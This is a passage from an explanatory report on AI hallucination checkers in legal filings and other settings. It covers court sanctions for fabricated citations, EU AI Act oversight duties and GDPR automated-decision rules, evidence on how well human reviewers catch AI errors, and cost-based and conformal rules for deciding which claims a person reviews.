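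Asking a second tool about a doubtful case can also reinforce the error. In March, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) described another filing, in which a lawyer reported that Google's AI search would identify many of his fabricated cases as real. Lawyers can trust false citations even without a tool confirming them. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that defense lawyers in a criminal case checked their first few citations, found them accurate and assumed the rest were too. The prosecutor didn't check them either, and the judge's staff found the errors.

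A false citation that a check misses can also mislead a judge. Michael Wilner, a retired judge deciding disputes in a California case, found some citations so persuasive that he almost included them in an order before discovering they were false. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that the law firms had to pay $31,100.

### Whether a case exists and what it supports

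A legal citation normally gives the volume and page where a decision begins, so software can look up the decision. One of Feldman's later filings cited "*Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC*, 908 F.3d 49". Page 49 of that volume is in the middle of an opinion about a criminal conviction. Feldman defended himself with a search result for a real case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC*, from a different volume and year. A program that opened the cited page would have flagged the error, which a comparison of names alone might have missed.

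Software can also search a decision for a quotation, allowing for omitted words and changes in brackets. That would have exposed the *Heckert* quotation. But a real decision, quoted accurately, may still not support the lawyer's argument. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a lawyer cited a real decision for two phrases it does not contain, an error a text search could detect. He also cited it as authority on when courts should presume that an agency's records are complete, a subject the decision does not address. Someone has to read the decision to confirm that, because a court can discuss a subject without using its usual name.

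Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, call the missing property "legal warrant". A claim has warrant if the cited authority exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant legal setting, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status the writer claims for it. A dissenting opinion, for instance, can be real, recent and directly relevant without being binding law.

The main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of yes can cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An entailment model that compared "the rule gives 30 days" with the text of the first provision would correctly mark the claim as supported, even though the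 30-day limit doesn't apply to this person.

| Question | Failure | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a case at the cited volume and page? | The invented *Himmelstein* citation | Software with a complete database |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | *Heckert* and "frivolous litigation tactics" | Software with the full text |
| Does it support the claim? | *Fivehouse* and the agency's records | A lawyer who reads it |
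| Does it apply to this court and these facts? | The 30-day limit in a case against an agency | A lawyer who knows the case |
| Is it still good law on the relevant date? | A decision that a later court has overruled | Software can list later decisions; a lawyer judges their effect |

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their scheme on 18 answers containing 42 pairs of claims and authorities. They wrote the answers themselves and chose real, on-topic citations, so the pilot shows that reviewers can distinguish whether an authority exists from whether it supports a claim, but not how often real systems confuse the two. They would let a language model propose verdicts on support, but want an expert to confirm each verdict on high-risk matters such as deadlines and eligibility. A model may accept a source that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. If it is too strict, it may also reject a sound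 legal inference, and a database search can't correct that false alarm.

Specialized legal products don't remove the need for this reading. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such filings, includes a 2025 California case in which lawyers who had used Lexis+ AI pointed out that its maker advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". Their filing cited one fabricated case and misrepresented two real ones. Even if the advertisement had been accurate about which cases exist, it would not have covered the misrepresentations.

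False alarms are harder to find in court records. The closest example involves Dela Torre, who used ChatGPT to represent herself against the insurer Nippon. She cited "*Carr v. Gateway*" as a 2013 federal decision on employee benefits, and Nippon said the case did not exist and was a ChatGPT hallucination. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* reports that a real case of that name had a similar outcome, but the Supreme Court of Illinois decided it in 2011, and it was about consumer protection. The citation was therefore false, as Nippon said, although the case was not entirely invented.

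No clear example has turned up of a court treating a fully accurate citation as a fabrication. Checkers may still flag accurate citations often, because few of these errors would appear in published opinions. A lawyer can usually end such a dispute by producing the case, which leaves a judge little reason to publish an opinion about it.

### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors in England and Wales. In *Effective supervision*, guidance updated in June 2026, the SRA says firms should give AI-assisted work "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised individual, such as a solicitor, must keep ultimate responsibility for the work.

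The guidance doesn't define "appropriate" for AI. For supervision in general, it lets firms match how much they check to the risk. A supervisor may need some awareness of every file in high-risk work, but can look at a small sample of routine, low-risk work. The sample should include work the junior person did not ask the supervisor to see. The same principle would rule out opening only the citations a checker flagged.

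The SRA asks for more when the work goes to court. In its August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), it expects solicitors to be assured that every case they name is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances the argument. This means checking whether a case supports the argument as well as whether it exists. The notice followed 42 reports of possible misuse in about a year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026).

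### The argument from accountability

Courts and regulators have a reason to hold a named person responsible however accurate the software is. AI has no separate legal personality, as the SRA points out, so a court can't fine a checker, question it under oath or bar it from practice. If a lawyer could escape blame by showing that a program had passed the citations, the client and the opponent would suffer from the missed error, and nobody who could have prevented it would have to answer for it. Lawyers are in a position to prevent such errors because they choose the program, know the case and can open the cited decision.

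The same rule applies when a lawyer relies on other people. In a case described in Lowering the Bar's *It Was Only a Matter of Time*, two local lawyers said they had not known their colleagues elsewhere had used AI. They admitted they hadn't reviewed what those colleagues sent them, and the judge sanctioned them too.

But a duty to review doesn't give anyone the time or skill to do it. Feldman said he had given up Westlaw because of its cost and had no time to visit a law library. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer in a case about federal layoffs blamed "tight time constraints" for false quotations in a motion that Claude had drafted. These are poor excuses. Failla pointed out that other briefs in Feldman's case had already cited the *Himmelstein* decision he needed. But the excuses may still explain the errors.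 A solicitor who must approve a brief in 20 minutes will probably accept the checker's verdicts, and the signature will then show who is to blame for an error but won't have prevented it.

Taranukhin and Shwartz budget 125 to 250 expert hours to check 1,500 to 3,000 claims paired with authorities, or about five minutes a pair. At that rate, a brief with 60 citations would take about five hours. Unfamiliar law would take longer, and a reviewer without the right training might miss an exception to a rule.

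The reply to this objection is that liability gives firms a reason to provide both time and training. The SRA explicitly treats both as the firm's responsibility. In one of its fictional case studies, a solicitor with a full caseload supervises ten paralegals and has time to look at their work only every few months, which the SRA would not consider effective supervision. In another, a firm says it has too many high-risk files to check more than a small sample, and the SRA answers that it should "resource its supervision accordingly". Some courts also penalize the firm directly. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Illinois case in which the judge ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500.

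Whether a fine is large enough to make checking worthwhile depends on how likely a firm is to have to pay it. Suppose that five hours of checking costs a firm $1,500. If the only penalty is $10,000, skipping the check saves money on average unless the chance of a penalty is above 15%. With a penalty of $59,500, the combined amount in the Illinois case, that threshold falls to about 2.5%. A firm that trusts its checker may think the chance is even lower, and it could be right, because opponents don't always notice false citations. Noland's opponents seem to have learned of the false citations only when the court raised the matter.

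Penalties can go beyond fines. After Feldman filed false citations in three separate submissions, Failla entered a default judgment against his client, which lost without a decision on its defense. The client's remaining remedy is presumably a malpractice suit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). Courts are also giving lawyers reasons to check their opponents' citations. The *Noland* court declined to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported the fabrications. Another court, quoted by the ABA Journal, said that lawyers must do a basic check of the cases their opponents cite.

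There is still little evidence that liability changes behavior. UIC Law Library counted more than 225 federal cases involving AI errors in the first quarter of 2026, almost three years after a New York judge sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citations that ChatGPT made up. Lawyers' use of AI has grown since then, and nobody has counted the false citations that firms caught before filing, so deterrence may be working better than it appears from the total. Money alone doesn't guarantee a careful check, either. Pinsent Masons, a large firm, submitted hallucinated references and then used AI to write a letter of explanation that was also wrong, according to Chambers' *What are the risks of using AI for law firms*.

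Liability is most likely to help when it falls on whoever sets the workload. A partner who faces part of the fine can move a deadline or assign a second lawyer, which a junior employee usually can't do. A lawyer working alone has to find the five hours themselves. People who represent themselves have no firm to help them and often no legal training. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that these people may treat an AI answer as the best legal guidance they can get.

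## European law on human oversight and automated decisions

Judges sanction lawyers for false citations only after the lawyers have filed them, but two European Union laws set rules in advance. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions made about people without human involvement. Neither law mentions hallucination checkers, and most checkers fall outside the strictest parts of both.

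### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a web copy of the text as it stood in July 2026, lists five things these people must be able to do. The right-hand column shows what each might mean for a checker.

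| What overseers must be able to do | Possible meaning for a hallucination checker |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Know its false-positive rate on the kind of text they review |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that both flags and passes can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "unsupported" means contradicted or just absent from the source |
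| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Release a text that the checker flagged |
| Interrupt the system | Switch off automatic blocking when false alarms surge |

These measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organization that uses it. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in camera footage, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check for police and border authorities.

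It is hard to tell whether a provider has met these requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess effective oversight, which includes keeping overseers aware of automation bias. Showing that a warning about this bias appeared on the screen doesn't prove that anyone resisted it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

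### Later dates and missing standards

These duties, including those in Article 14, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a month before that date. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

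The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A system that conforms to an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so providers would learn from the standards what effective oversight means in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

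If a provider lawfully put a model of a high-risk system on the market before the new duties apply, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them until the design changes significantly. Checkers often depend on a language model that the provider replaces every few months, so they may soon lose this exemption, although it isn't obvious which updates would count as significant.

### Why most checkers are not high-risk

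Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, migration and justice. It does not list screening conference papers or filtering a shop's chatbot answers. Checking a lawyer's brief isn't listed either, because the entry on justice covers systems that assist judges or people who settle disputes out of court.

The official example closest to a hallucination checker is a plagiarism checker. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classifies systems that grade work counting toward a final mark as high-risk, but not a program that checks homework for plagiarism. By analogy, a university could probably check essays for invented references without using a high-risk system. If the checker's flags fed into an automatic grade, the system would probably be high-risk.

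A checker can also be high-risk as part of a larger system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which were open for comment until July, treat several linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Suppose a benefits office uses one program to summarize applications and recommend decisions, and a checker to remove unsupported statements from the summaries. A false alarm could delete the fact that made an applicant eligible, even though the checker looks like quality control. Under the draft, the office would have to consider the two programs together, and the combination would be high-risk.

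Putting an official at the end of the process would not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission says that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that a provider can't avoid the category simply by requiring human involvement. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out four exceptions for systems that would otherwise be on the list. They cover systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve finished human work, detect departures from past decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behavior.

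The draft guidelines give software that flags errors in finished human work as an example of the exception for such work. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* similarly exempts a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out unresolved factual questions. But a hallucination checker usually examines text that an AI system wrote, so there may be no finished human work to improve. The same checker could therefore be exempt if a judge wrote the draft judgment but part of a high-risk system if a language model wrote it.

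The other exceptions are also narrower than they sound. The exception for procedural tasks covers sorting documents into folders but not labeling them "useful" or "less useful". The exception for preparatory tasks can cover finding the relevant legal provisions, but not a recommendation or an evaluation of the particular case. Neither exception would probably cover a score for how well the file supports an applicant's claims.

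Medical checkers could fall under the rules another way, because the Act also covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, including medical devices, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A checker built into such a device to stop wrong doses from reaching patients would seem to fit that definition, while one that only improves the wording would not.

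### A score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to personal data whether or not the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that a decision meeting all three is prohibited in principle, so the person doesn't have to object first.

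The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An organization might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the machine proposes. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about the logic behind it and for the erasure of the data. SCHUFA had produced the score automatically but had not refused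 the loan itself, so the court had to decide whether a score that someone else uses can be a "decision".

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

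The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't have the information, as TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* points out. The Court did not settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to the law firm Michalsons, it sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

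### A flag that an official almost always follows

This invented case shows how the same reasoning might apply to a checker. A housing office receives 1,000 applications, and a program tests one important claim in each against the applicant's documents. It makes the same mistakes as the checker in the 1,000-claim example, so it flags 124 applications, of which 97 are sound. An official looks at each flag and refuses 120 of the 124 applications.

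Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a court could treat the flag as the decision, even though the official is formally in charge. The program produces the flag without human help, a flag leads to refusal in 97% of cases, and losing a housing benefit is serious. At least 93 of the 120 refusals would rest on false alarms.

A court could also distinguish the two cases because the SCHUFA ruling concerned the probability that someone would be able to pay in the future, whereas this flag concerns whether documents support a statement. An official who agrees with most flags may still be judging each case. If 97% of the flags were correct, a careful official who opened every file would also refuse about 97% of the flagged applications. To show that the refusals were the official's own decisions, the office would need to know how often the checker's flags are correct and keep a record of what the official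 examined.

Few of the uses in earlier sections would come this close to falling under Article 22. A blocked chatbot answer rarely has a significant effect on anyone, although a two-year ban from a research conference might.

Under both laws, the formal presence of a person is not decisive. The AI Act classifies most systems before anyone uses them, by what the provider intends them to do. The SCHUFA test depends on how people then use the output, so two offices with the same checker could be in different legal positions.

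### The argument for required review

The case for making human review compulsory depends on four premises:

1. Checkers make mistakes that harm people.
2. People are able to catch those mistakes.
3. People who are given the job will in fact catch them.
4. The harm they prevent is greater than the cost of the review.

Tests of citation and medical checkers leave little doubt about the first. The second and third are easy to confuse. A doctor may, for example, be able to recognize a wrong dose and still approve it at the end of a long day.

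Ben Green disputes both in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because a person appears to be guarding against the faults. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

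### Whether people can catch the errors

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The differences below are in standard deviations so that they can be compared between tasks.

| Comparison | Average difference |
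|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

AI help improved people's performance, but people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Losses were typical when people chose between options, as someone reviewing a flag does. Explanations of the AI system's output made no significant difference.

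The negative average doesn't refute the second premise, because it doesn't measure whether the combination beats the checker alone, which is what matters in deciding whether to require review. Adding a person clearly improved on the AI system's results where people were better than the system, but made them worse where the system was better. Review should therefore help most where the reviewer has an advantage, such as access to a book missing from the checker's database. It could do harm if a reviewer with no medical training overruled a good checker on dosage.

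The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most involved much weaker AI systems than today's. Few involved a task like reviewing a queue of hallucination flags. Better checkers would outperform human reviewers more often, which would weaken the case for human review on accuracy alone.

Defenders of oversight can fairly reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure, because a reviewer who makes a few extra small mistakes may be worth having if they prevent a disaster. This argument assumes that the reviewer notices the serious errors.

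### Whether people will catch them

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 practicing primary care doctors. The doctors worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

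On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four errors. Depending on the draft, between 35 and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed reply unchanged. The doctors were qualified, knew this kind of task and could rewrite or discard the draft, so the power to override that Article 14 requires was not enough to ensure that they caught the errors.

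The study was small, involved no risk to real patients and did not use a hallucination checker. The doctors received fluent drafts with unmarked errors, like someone reading text that a checker has wrongly passed. Missing such an error is what psychologists call an error of omission, because the person fails to act when the machine gives no warning. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice, for example by upholding a false alarm. A flag directs attention to a particular sentence, so reviewers may well do better with false alarms than these doctors did with unmarked errors.

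They would still miss some. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people with the evidence in front of them accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The doctors did much worse, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

Supporters of required review can answer that these failures come from badly designed review. An employer could give reviewers more time, show the source beside the flag, and plant known errors to see who catches them. This answer is reasonable and has some legal support, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But it changes the third premise to the claim that people will catch the errors under good conditions. A law that requires a reviewer without securing those conditions can't rely on that claim.

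### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

The fourth premise depends heavily on the third. In the 1,000-claim example, reviewing 124 flags at three minutes each takes about six hours. If a careful reviewer dismisses 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 10% of the correct flags, the review saves 87 sound claims and lets about three hallucinations through. Each sound claim saved takes about four minutes of review.

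A reviewer with strong automation bias who dismisses only 5% of both correct and false flags would save about five sound claims and let one hallucination through. If this reviewer also spends three minutes on each flag, the review time rises to about 75 minutes per sound claim saved. That might still be worthwhile if each false alarm made someone lose their housing benefit, but not if it only deleted a sentence from a product description.

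In practice, a biased reviewer would probably work faster, which would make the review cheaper but no more useful. The review may also do harm that the calculation leaves out, because an organization that believes its reviewers will catch false alarms may accept a checker it would otherwise have rejected.

Green would shift the burden of proof to public agencies, which would have to justify an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public could then review the plan. For a hallucination checker, the evidence could come from a trial in which officials review flags already known to be right or wrong. If the officials upheld nearly all the false alarms, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard. The SCHUFA judgment came after Green's paper and removes part of the problem it describes, because an agency can no longer be sure of avoiding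 Article 22 by adding a person who almost always agrees with the algorithm.

The strongest defense of required review is that a person who loses a benefit may be owed an explanation from someone who can change the outcome, regardless of how many errors reviewers catch. Courts hold lawyers responsible for their citations on similar grounds. Green objects that the named official may be blamed for an algorithm they had no real chance of correcting.

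That objection is weaker when the affected person takes part in the review, as they can when they contest a decision under Article 22. An official who only rereads the flag has the same documents the checker used, but an applicant can explain that a missing page is in another file and bring a copy.

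## Deciding which claims a person should review

An organization that can't carefully review every verdict could have people review only the doubtful ones. The checker would pass claims that are very probably sound and act by itself on those that are very probably hallucinations, for example by deleting them. A person would decide the rest. Statisticians call this third choice a reject option, and the standard rule for using it is one Chow published in 1970.

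### Pass, act or review

Suppose that passing a hallucination carries a loss of 100 units, treating a sound claim as a hallucination carries a loss of 10, and a review carries a loss of 2. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that a claim is a hallucination, the expected loss is 100p for passing it, 10(1 − p) for treating it as a hallucination, and 2 for reviewing it, whatever p is.

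Passing a claim has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 100p is less than 2, so when p is below 2%. Acting without review has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 10(1 − p) is less than 2, so when p is above 80%. A person should review claims with p between 2% and 80%.

| Probability of hallucination | Cost of passing | Cost of acting | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
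| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Pass |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | Review |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 2 | Review |
| 90% | 90 | 1 | 2 | Act |

A person reviews a claim when p, the probability that it is hallucinated, lies between two limits. The lower limit is (cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss), and the upper limit is 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a false alarm). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simplest version, in which both errors cost 1 and a review costs c, so a person decides whenever p is between c and 1 − c.

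Without a reviewer, the two-way cost rule would flag every claim with more than a 9.1% chance of being false. Review saves the most at that threshold, where passing the claim and flagging it without review each have an expected cost of about 9.1 units. A review that cost more than that would never be worthwhile.

Reviews can be expensive compared with the errors they prevent. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. At that ratio, a review saves money only when the program's decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. But the study measures the cost of an error by the business a company loses when customers leave, which excludes harm to anyone else.

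### Imperfect reviewers and limited staff

Real reviewers make mistakes, which adds to the cost of a review. If a reviewer catches a share r of hallucinations and wrongly rejects a share w of sound claims, the average cost of a review is

2 + 100p(1 − r) + 10(1 − p)w.

Comparing this with the costs of passing and acting gives new limits:

| Reviewer | Pass below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2% | 80% |
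| Catches 90% of hallucinations, wrongly rejects 10% of sound claims | 3.3% | 37% |
| Catches a third of hallucinations, never rejects a sound claim | 6.0% | 10.4% |

The range for review shrinks because each hallucination the reviewer misses still counts as a loss of 100. The reviewer in the last row catches about as many errors as the doctors did when they checked AI-drafted messages to patients with no flags to guide them.

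The reviewer's accuracy matters most on the claims the checker handles poorly. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Some evidence suggests that people and programs fail differently. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models checking clinical notes are especially bad at noticing omissions, whereas doctors in the message study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The two tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

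If there are too few reviewers for the whole middle range, the organization can raise the cost it assigns to each review until the reviewers can handle the queue. At a cost of 5 instead of 2, a perfect reviewer would see only claims between 5% and 50%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a similar method by Pietraszek, which minimizes the cost of errors while keeping the share of undecided cases below a set limit.

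Limited staff should therefore not always start with the claims that look worst, since the program can act on those. Starting there does make sense where the program isn't allowed to act. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this on answers about company filings from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that got 30% of them wrong. Reviewing a random fifth of the answers would catch 20% of the errors. Reviewing the fifth ranked most suspicious by a classifier of the model's internal activations would catch 45%, a large improvement that would still miss more than half of the errors.

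Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. The second system's confidence was probably a better guide to its mistakes.

### When the score is not a probability

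Like the two-way rule, Chow's rule depends on calibrated scores. In theory it needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

Under the example costs, the program built by Mulakkayala and colleagues would act alone on claims with a support score below 0.10. But only 46% of those claims were hallucinations, so acting would cost 5.4 units per claim, compared with 2 for a review. About 3% of claims with a score of at least 0.90 were hallucinations, which is too many to pass these claims without review, although the share would be lower in ordinary text.

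Language models also tend to give round numbers. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each of thousands of emails was phishing or spam. The model used only 11 different values, none between 0 and 5%. Scores like these can't separate a 1% risk from a 4% risk, even though only the 4% risk needs review under the example costs.

A threshold or rule that works on one kind of text or task may fail on another. Shapiro and colleagues chose a single threshold for their checker on a collection in which the share of hallucinated answers ranged from about 30% to 95% across categories, so the threshold would need resetting for text where only 2% of answers are hallucinated. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tuned rules for calling in a person on three kinds of task and then applied them to a fourth. When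 the fourth task was finding evidence, the rules missed up to half of the cases that needed a person.

### A test on real peer reviews

Peer reviews of research papers are a realistic place to try the cost rule, because few of them contain hallucinations. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as any claim in a review that the submitted paper contradicts or does not support, including mistakes by human reviewers. For example, one reviewer asked why a confidence threshold was 0.5, but the paper had set it at 0.2.

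Most of the benchmark consists of human-written reviews into which a language model has inserted errors. For a more realistic test, two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers, without seeing any checker's output. They found hallucinations in 20 of the reviews, or 1.7%.

| Checker | Hallucinations caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
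| Qwen3-32B, trained on *HalluPeer* | 20 | 252 | 100% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, without that training | 19 | 337 | 95% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 0.3% |

Suppose nobody checks the flags, and 20 of 1,000 reviews (2%) contain hallucinations. The trained Qwen model would catch all 20 and raise about 217 false alarms among the other 980 reviews. Opus would catch 17 and raise about three false alarms. Qwen would therefore catch three more hallucinations but raise about 214 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 71 times (214 ÷ 3) as much harm as a false alarm.

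That figure is very uncertain because the test included only 20 real hallucinations. Catching all 20 is consistent with a true recall as low as 83%, and catching 17 is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 62% to 97%. If Qwen's real advantage in recall were 5 percentage points instead of 15, a miss would have to be 214 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Adding a perfect reviewer and the example costs gives these totals for the 1,161 reviews in the test:

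| Policy | Misses | False alarms acted on | Human checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on Opus's flags | 3 | 3 | 0 | 330 |
| A person checks Opus's flags | 3 | 0 | 20 | 340 |
| A person checks Qwen's flags | 0 | 0 | 272 | 544 |
| Pass everything | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| A person checks everything | 0 | 0 | 1,161 | 2,322 |

Acting on Opus's flags without review is slightly better than having a person check them, because 85% were correct, just above the 80% minimum for skipping review. If we weighted a false alarm at 20 instead of 10, the minimum would be 90% and a person should check them.

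A conference could also have someone check the reviews that only Qwen flagged. There were about 250 of these, and three (about 1.2%) contained hallucinations. That is below the 2% limit, so under the example costs it would cost less to pass them unchecked. Checking them would be worthwhile if a miss cost more than about 168 units.

Lin and colleagues recommend using the trained Qwen model for screening and letting a person or a stronger model make the final decision. That suits a conference that considers missed hallucinations very serious, but its staff would have to stay alert while reviewing more than 12 false alarms for every real hallucination.

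### Thresholds that bound an error rate

Conformal methods can set a threshold without calibrated probabilities. They need only a set of human-labeled examples and scores that rank claims by how suspect they are.

Suppose an organization wants its checker to flag at most 1% of sound claims. It collects 999 claims that people have confirmed as sound, and the checker scores them. The checker then flags a new claim only if its score is among the ten highest of all 1,000. If the new claim is sound and resembles the examples, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so its chance of being flagged is at most 1%.

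Given n examples, k of which score at least as high as the new claim, the checker calculates (1 + k)/(n + 1) and flags the claim if the result is at or below the chosen error rate. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses this method to bound false alarms. An organization can bound misses instead by using confirmed hallucinations as the examples.

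A guarantee that a checker will catch a set share of hallucinations doesn't limit its false alarms. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set thresholds to catch 95% of hallucinations, using scores based on how similar an answer was to its source. On real hallucinations from ChatGPT, the checker caught 94.5% but also flagged every sound answer. On RAGTruth, it caught the same share and flagged 88% of the sound answers. Sinha points out that a checker can meet such a target by flagging everything, which makes the guarantee useless when the scores don't separate sound answers from hallucinations.

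Limiting false alarms means missing more errors. Bista and colleagues set a 1% limit on false alarms for their email filter. With Claude Sonnet 4, an ordinary threshold produced a false alarm rate of 4.0%, while a conformal threshold lowered it to 0.8% but reduced recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Even with the conformal threshold, if only 2% of emails were unwanted, about 69% of Claude's flags would be correct, which is too few for automatic action under the example costs.

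The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the examples, a condition called exchangeability. Bista and colleagues set a threshold for another classifier using legitimate emails from Enron. When they tested it on a different collection, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, twice the target. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in programs that delete doubtful claims from AI answers. With strict targets, these programs also left some answers empty or nearly empty, and an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims.

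Despite these limits, conformal thresholds fit the three-way scheme well. Bista and colleagues propose clearing most emails automatically, sending suspicious ones to an analyst or specialist, and blocking only the most suspicious, with staff able to reverse any block. If the assumption holds, the filter would block at most 0.5% of legitimate emails.

### Helping reviewers decide

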